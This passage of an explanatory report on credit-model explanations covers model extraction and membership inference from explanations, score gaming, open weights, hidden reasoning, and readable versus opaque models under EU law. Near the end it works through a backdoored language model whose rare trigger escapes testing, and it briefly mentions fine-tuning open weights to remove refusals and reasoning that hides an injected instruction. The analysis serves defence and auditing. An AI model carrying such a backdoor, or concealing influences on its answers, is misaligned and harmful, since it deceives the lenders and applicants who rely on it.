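If the letter also includes p, the applicant can recover the weights by dividing these numbers by p × (1 − p) ≈ 0.22. The applicant can also calculate z from p, then subtract the three inputs' contributions to get the constant, −3. Someone who saw only exact probabilities would need four of them to find the three weights and the constant.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer. The gradient is constant within each region where such a network acts as a weighted sum, and it jumps at the border between regions. The attacker searches along a line for these jumps. Each jump reveals the weights of one node except for their overall sign, which the attacker can find with a few more queries. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than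 the number of nodes and doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

For deeper networks, the researchers trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger image networks, and they helped very little in one test where the attacker guessed the wrong type of network.

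### What a counterfactual gives away

A counterfactual explanation tells a declined applicant about a point at the edge of the lender's decision rule. Take the two-weight formula again, but measure time in the job in decades, so that the weights are 4 and −1. For the applicant who owes 50% of a year's income and has held a job for half a decade, the nearest approved application has debts of 33.6% and 0.541 decades in the job. The changes are −0.164 and +0.041. They are in the same ratio as the weights, because the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. The applicant can now work out that the lender approves anyone for whom

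4 × (debts ÷ yearly income) − (decades in job) < 0.80

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved that one exact counterfactual is enough to copy any linear model if the program measures distance as the length of a straight line. If the program instead adds up the sizes of the changes, it may suggest changing only one input, and the attacker could need one more counterfactual than there are inputs. The proof assumes that the program always finds the exact nearest point and that inputs can take any value. A letter that gave an approximate figure, such as "about a third of your income", would reveal less.

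*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, an attacker used counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93% of US census records after 1,000 queries, despite knowing only the distribution of each input separately. Another attack recovered decision trees exactly. Large networks remained much harder to copy. Copying an image classifier to 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries with gradients, compared with 20 million without them.

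Switching explanations off doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can query the model and compute approximate explanations themselves. Copying a model lets attackers avoid the developer's fees, and it also helps them find ways to evade the model. A fraud ring, for example, could test thousands of false applications on a copy of a lender's model without the lender noticing. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites work in which explanations reduced the number of queries needed for both copying and this kind of evasion.

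### Who was in the training data

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the lender's archive would know that the neighbour had once borrowed money there.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient explanations can reveal this. Models tend to be more certain about records they trained on, and certainty makes the gradient smaller. In the formula above, p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.02 when p is 2%, so the numbers in the explanation are roughly 13 times smaller. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its explanation varies little across the inputs:

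Σ (φᵢ − average φ)² ≤ τ

Here φᵢ is the number the explanation gives for input i, and τ is a threshold the attacker can set by training similar models.

The attack worked on shopping records with 600 inputs and hospital records with 6,170, where the models had partly memorised their training data. On two datasets with far fewer inputs, including census records, it did no better than guessing. The lender's screening model has only a handful of inputs, so it may leak little in this way. Explanations that show the past records that most influenced a decision were much riskier. On data with many inputs, an attacker could reconstruct almost the whole training set, and records from minorities were especially exposed.

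Newer attacks use the distance to the counterfactual to infer who was in the training data. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attack on home-equity credit records correctly flagged 5.1% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, about 84% of the flagged people would be in the training data if half the candidates were, but only 36% if a tenth were. The same attack performed about as well as guessing on several other models. Averages can hide this kind of leak because an attacker may be able to identify a few people confidently and learn nothing about the rest.

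An explanation can also reveal the application it describes. If someone knows that the weight on debts is 4 and finds a letter saying "your debts added 2 to your score", they can work out that the applicant owes half a year's income. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that recovered private inputs from leaked Shapley values, including tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The lender should therefore protect these letters as carefully as the applications.

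### What applicants do with a published rule

Suppose an applicant earns 60,000 dollars, owes 30,000 and has held a job for five years. The two-weight formula gives an 18% chance of default. If the applicant knows the formula and repays 11,000 dollars out of earnings, the estimate falls to 9.7%, and the lender approves a borrower who is in fact safer. But the applicant could also borrow the 11,000 dollars from a brother and use it to pay off the bank. The applicant would still owe 30,000 dollars, but the estimate would fall to 9.7% because the brother's loan isn't in any credit file.

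Researchers call the second response *gaming*. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who change how they spend on different credit cards without becoming more likely to repay.

Americans have bought better credit scores in this way. For $1,000 to $2,000, a "credit repair" company adds a customer, in name only, to a stranger's old and well-managed credit card account, so that the account's history appears in the customer's credit record. Avery, Brevoort and Canner studied this practice, called *piggybacking*, in *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010). *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) reports their later estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher credit category.

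FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore accounts on which the applicant was only an authorised user. After being warned that this might break a rule protecting spouses who share accounts, it gave those accounts less weight instead. Ignoring the accounts would have left overall accuracy about the same but made scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. The lender faces a similar choice with any input that is informative but easy to fake.

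SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, has published its scoring rule. It now calculates its score from twelve criteria, and consumers can add up the points themselves. According to PwC Legal, the old method used about 250 data points, and the new one automatically gives a person with no payment problems 264 of the maximum 999 points.

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes people who felt forced to choose contracts and providers with their score in mind. One complained of losing points for switching to cheaper providers. Someone who stays with an expensive phone company to protect a score has changed what SCHUFA measures but has less money to repay debts. Other people still couldn't tell why their scores had fallen or how to improve them. The federation selected especially striking cases,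 so they don't show how common these problems are.

Keeping the rule secret can also backfire. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. When applicants know the rule, those who can't meet it have no reason to change anything, so their applications stay honest. When they have to guess, some change their details without benefit, and the lender learns less from each application. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the lender's mistakes by the number of different applicants who could make themselves look the same. The proof assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that applicants know the past rules, so it doesn't show that secrecy usually fails.

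### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle works well in cryptography because a key is short and random, and its owner can easily replace a leaked key without changing the cipher's design.

A trained model's weights are both its design and its secret. Unlike a random key, they reflect real patterns in the lender's records, so a competitor with similar records could learn much the same rule. They are also hard to replace, because a model retrained on the same loans after a leak would probably approve many of the same false applications. And the weights can leak through ordinary use, as the gradient letters showed, whereas a good cipher doesn't reveal its key however many messages people send.

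The principle is still a useful test of the rest of the system. Shokri and colleagues cite it when they assume that the attacker knows a model's structure and training settings. The lender could likewise assume that fraudsters know its formula, and choose safeguards that work anyway. Suppose it phones the employers of a randomly chosen 5% of applicants. It can announce this policy, because a fraud ring still won't know which applications will be checked. The random choice works like a key, and the lender makes a new one for every application. If the ring sends 300 applications with false jobs, the lender will check about 15 of them, and the chance that it checks none is about one in five million.

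An attacker can use the same principle. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable stay hidden even from someone who can read every weight, because only the attacker has the secret key.

### Publishing a model's weights

Supporters of *open weights* argue that outsiders can't properly examine a model they can only query. Much of the evidence on hidden behaviour supports this. Downloadable weights let researchers plant and search for backdoors, measure internal activity and compare chains of thought across a dozen or more models. The lender could also run a downloaded model on its own server and keep the same version indefinitely.

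But attackers can download the weights too. They can compute gradients for an input attack directly, test attacks on their own computers without anyone counting their attempts, and train the model a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that discovers a weakness in a model it hosts can block requests or replace the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

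Publishing a model's weights helps attackers more when the model is hard to reconstruct. Secrecy does little to protect the two-weight formula, because anyone could reconstruct it from a letter or two. It protects a large language model better, because the reconstruction attacks above either apply to small models or need millions of queries to imitate an image classifier. But attacks developed on one model often work on another, as the prompt-injection competition showed, so keeping weights secret makes attacks harder without preventing them.

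### Hiding a model's reasoning

Several developers show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full text. A competitor could collect a model's reasoning and train another model to imitate it, a technique called *distillation*. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning without training the model to make it presentable, and didn't want users to see the unfiltered text.

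The concern about copying is plausible. In experiments on image classifiers that Oksuz and colleagues review, training a copy on explanations as well as answers raised its accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. But those explanations were numerical, so we can't tell from these results how much a language model's written reasoning would help a competitor.

Critics object that hiding the text also removes evidence that users need. Young found that a chain of thought can mention an influence that the final answer leaves out. If the lender's language model had followed an instruction in a bank statement, the summary might omit that instruction even if the full reasoning included it. The lender would then depend on the developer to notice. A developer could partly address this objection by giving the full text to selected auditors, or to customers investigating a particular failure, while limiting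 how much anyone could collect for training.

### Giving different people different information

The lender doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Layered disclosure* gives each group the information it needs.

| Who receives it | What they receive | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The inputs, error rates and approval rates by group | Which inputs are worth faking |
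| An applicant | The main reasons and a rounded counterfactual | An approximate point on the boundary |
| An auditor bound by confidentiality | Weights, training records and full reasoning | Nearly everything, if the auditor is careless or dishonest |

A single applicant learns little from one letter with rounded numbers, but a fraud ring that sends 300 applications can learn more by combining the answers. Limiting the number of queries helps less when an attack needs only a few. Adding noise to explanations has mixed results. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, the noise changed the accuracy of stolen models by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, changes to the explanations reduced membership leaks by 46.5% to 95% while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. So the lender has to test a defence against the particular leak it wants to prevent.

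Confidential audits avoid most of these leaks, but the public then has to trust the auditor. People have more reason to trust an independent auditor who chooses which records to examine and can publish the conclusions than one who sees only what the lender selects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, and the Court of Justice had to decide what the company was required to tell her.

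The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

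If a company believes that this information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The lender could therefore keep its weights confidential while a judge examined them, but it couldn't automatically refuse to tell the nurse anything on grounds of secrecy. The authority or court would still have to consider how precise an answer to allow, because an exact account of what would have changed the result can reveal a linear model's whole decision rule.

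## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

Explanations take work to produce, can leak a model's rule and sometimes mislead the people who read them. If the lender could show that its model is nearly always right, it might reasonably ask why it should explain anything. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this mainly in medicine and criminal justice, where someone can die or lose their freedom because of a wrong decision.

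### The case for a good record

The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" if they miss more diseases.

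A well-known case seems to support the need for explanation. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. But somebody still has to notice when a model is predicting something other than what the decision requires, and that is easier if people can read the model.

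*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that favoring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. The more accurate system won't save patients if doctors refuse to use it.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque models with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can include tests against known answers, checks that results don't depend on arbitrary details of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They also doubt that explanation programs solve the problem of opacity. If a program draws a heat map of what influenced a model, the user needs a reason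 to trust that program, and a second program that explained the first would need explaining too.

They add that a reliable result justifies a belief but not necessarily an action. Two doctors may both trust an alert that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, a lender with an accurate estimate that an applicant has a 12% chance of default must still decide whether 10% is the right cutoff.

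### Mistakes that never reach the record

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a model can stop being reliable without anyone noticing. In their example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal area, and a model correctly treats doubtful scans from that area as serious. The factory then closes, but the model keeps recommending operations. Patients recover after having harmless tumours removed, so the operations look successful. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. They also note that, unlike aspirin's mechanism, many models change as they receive new data.

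Similarly, the lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid, but it could find out by lending to a few of them at random. Suppose it approves 200 such applicants, whose estimated risk of default averages 18%. It should expect about 36 defaults. If only 16 default, that is about 3.7 standard deviations below the expected number, so the model is almost certainly turning away good customers. This test doesn't require anyone to explain the model, which supports London's position.

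### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to both opaque models and the separate explanations people attach to them. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, they can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin would rather start with a model that people can understand.

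The main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret, and it takes more than 130 inputs. A learning algorithm produced a much shorter model from Florida records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

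On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

A long list of inputs also causes mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

With three entries, it is about 3%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see it immediately if they could read the model.

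Separate explanations can even lead people to blame a model for a fault it doesn't have. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, in a way the formula couldn't capture. That wouldn't make the scores fair, since either input could be a proxy for race, but it would change what a court or a programmer should do about them.

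Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as loan records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which led to significant improvements.

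Later evidence is mixed. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared three models on loans from the American platform Lending Club by measuring how often each model ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

| Model | How it works | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum, like the lender's two-weight formula | 66.5% |
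| XGBoost | Adds up many decision trees and is hard to read | 66.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Learns curves that people can inspect and adds them up | 67.4% |

The team didn't tune these models extensively, so XGBoost might do better with more tuning. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors gained 3 to 5 points on the same measure.

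*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on many datasets with Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Its top listed method scored 1,569, the explainable boosting machine 1,292 and linear models 919. Under the usual Elo formula, the better method wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The top method should therefore beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83% of datasets and a linear model on about 98%. But Elo ratings measure how often a method wins, not by how much, so the margins may be small. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

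The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking of readable methods on yes-or-no predictions. The lender makes this kind of prediction, so it should try several methods on its own loans.

Opaque models have also improved. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks *tabular foundation models* highest. These models can make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. The lender could give one its old loans and a new application, and get an estimate immediately.

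Researchers have begun to build readable predictors on top of these models. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system in which a foundation model picks out past cases similar to the new one. The system then adjusts a general weighted sum to fit those cases and uses the adjusted sum to make the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses, but it beat CatBoost, a popular tree-based method, in 266 of them.

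For the lender, a gap of 1.1 points would mean about 550 more wrong predictions per 50,000 applications. In return, a loan officer could see exactly what each input added to an applicant's score, but not why the foundation model treated certain past borrowers as similar. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes another partly readable design, which shows how much weight each past case received. It came within 0.12 points of a comparable opaque model on 55 datasets.

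For loan records, a readable model may be anywhere from zero to several points less accurate. None of these studies covers the language model that reads bank statements, which has no readable equivalent.

### A trigger that tests won't hit

London's comparison with medicine is weaker when someone wants the system to fail. A fraud ring profits if a loan model fails for a chosen applicant, but no one has a similar motive to make aspirin stop working for a particular patient.

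Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the lender's language model, and the trigger is one particular sequence of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that a random four-token string matches the trigger is

(1 ÷ 50,000)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹

or 1.6 in 10 to the 19th. A document of 1,000 tokens has 997 places where the sequence could start, so its chance of containing the trigger is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even if the lender tested the model on a billion random documents, the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about one in six million. Real documents aren't random, and a trigger made of common words would turn up sooner, but an attacker can choose an uncommon sequence.

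A clean test record is therefore almost no evidence against this backdoor. If the lender thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the billion tests, it should still think so afterwards, because a model with the backdoor would almost certainly pass too. The lender could correctly conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate on such documents is below three in a billion, yet the model would fail every time the attacker used the trigger.

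All the kinds of evidence that Durán and Jongsma list could look excellent for this model. They could fairly reply that a process involving a dishonest supplier was never reliable, but then the lender needs evidence about who supplied the data and weights, as well as test results. Similarly, controls on manufacture and packaging protect drugs from tampering without requiring anyone to understand how the drugs work.

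Pan and colleagues treat the attacks a system should expect as part of its operational envelope, so claiming that a system is reliable on ordinary applications is different from claiming that it is reliable when a supplier is dishonest. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the model's written reasoning was invalid, so under their definition reliability partly depends on the quality of the reasoning.

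Explanations of the model's ordinary decisions wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the trigger plays no part in those decisions. Some backdoors can stay hidden even from someone who can inspect the model's weights. If the model were a formula small enough to read, the backdoor would be visible.

### What a readable rule can still get wrong

A readable rule can be out of date, as the two-weight formula was after the factory closed, or openly prejudiced. The Burgess model of 1928, which predicted whether prisoners would violate parole, gave people points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Reading such a rule helps only if the reader objects to it and can change it.

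Schwartz and colleagues found a stranger problem in their explainable boosting machine. When it combined loan size and income, it assigned a higher risk of default to people with small loans and high incomes than to people with large loans and low incomes. The researchers could see that this made no financial sense. Including combinations of inputs improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them all out with little loss of accuracy. A lender using an opaque model might never have found the pattern.

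Readable rules are also easier to game. Rudin answers that people can usually game a rule only if it was badly designed, and that raising your credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is true of an applicant who repays debts out of earnings, but one who repays them by borrowing from a brother can raise the score without becoming more creditworthy.

### Four kinds of loan model

The lender's screening model could be reliable, explainable, both or neither. In this table, "reliable" means defaults on ordinary applications match the model's estimates, and "explainable" means the lender can give true reasons for each decision.

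| | Explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Applicants may game the rule, and a postcode may act as a proxy for ethnicity. Random checks of applicants' claims and a comparison of approval rates between groups would reveal this. | The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden bias or an accidental pattern that hasn't yet caused trouble. Records of where data and weights came from may expose tampering. Paired applications and tests under changed conditions may expose the rest. |
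| **Not reliable** | The lender makes bad loans and turns away good borrowers, and officers may trust the model because its reasons sound sensible. Comparing estimates with later defaults, including those of some randomly approved applicants, would reveal this. | All these risks remain, and a repair may not last because nobody knows the cause. The same comparison would show that the model fails, but not why. |

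London and Rudin disagree mainly about the top right cell. If the readable model is only half a point less accurate than the opaque one, the lender has little reason to accept the risk of a hidden backdoor. A hospital would have a much better reason to choose an opaque model if the readable one missed many more tumours, provided the hospital could check who built the opaque model and keep testing it.

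### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*. Under the Act, neither a record of reliability nor an explanation can replace the other.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13, on transparency | The system's developer | Make the system clear enough for organisations to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits |
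| 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system's developer | Keep all three at an appropriate level throughout the system's life, with measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| 86, on explanation | The organisation that uses the system | Give people seriously affected by a decision a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

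A lender that builds its own model has all three duties. An opaque network with an excellent record might satisfy the accuracy requirement in Article 15 but leave the lender unable to answer the nurse's request under Article 86. If the lender used a readable formula that failed in a recession, it could answer the request but would not meet the accuracy requirement. Article 13 also connects reliability and transparency, because the developer must state the system's accuracy and can't do so without testing it.

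None of these articles requires a readable model, so the Act doesn't go as far as the ban Rudin suggested. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give people the same right. In the United States, lenders have to give declined applicants specific reasons, and telling them their score was too low isn't enough.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 15 will therefore apply to the lender's model from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its starting date is less certain.
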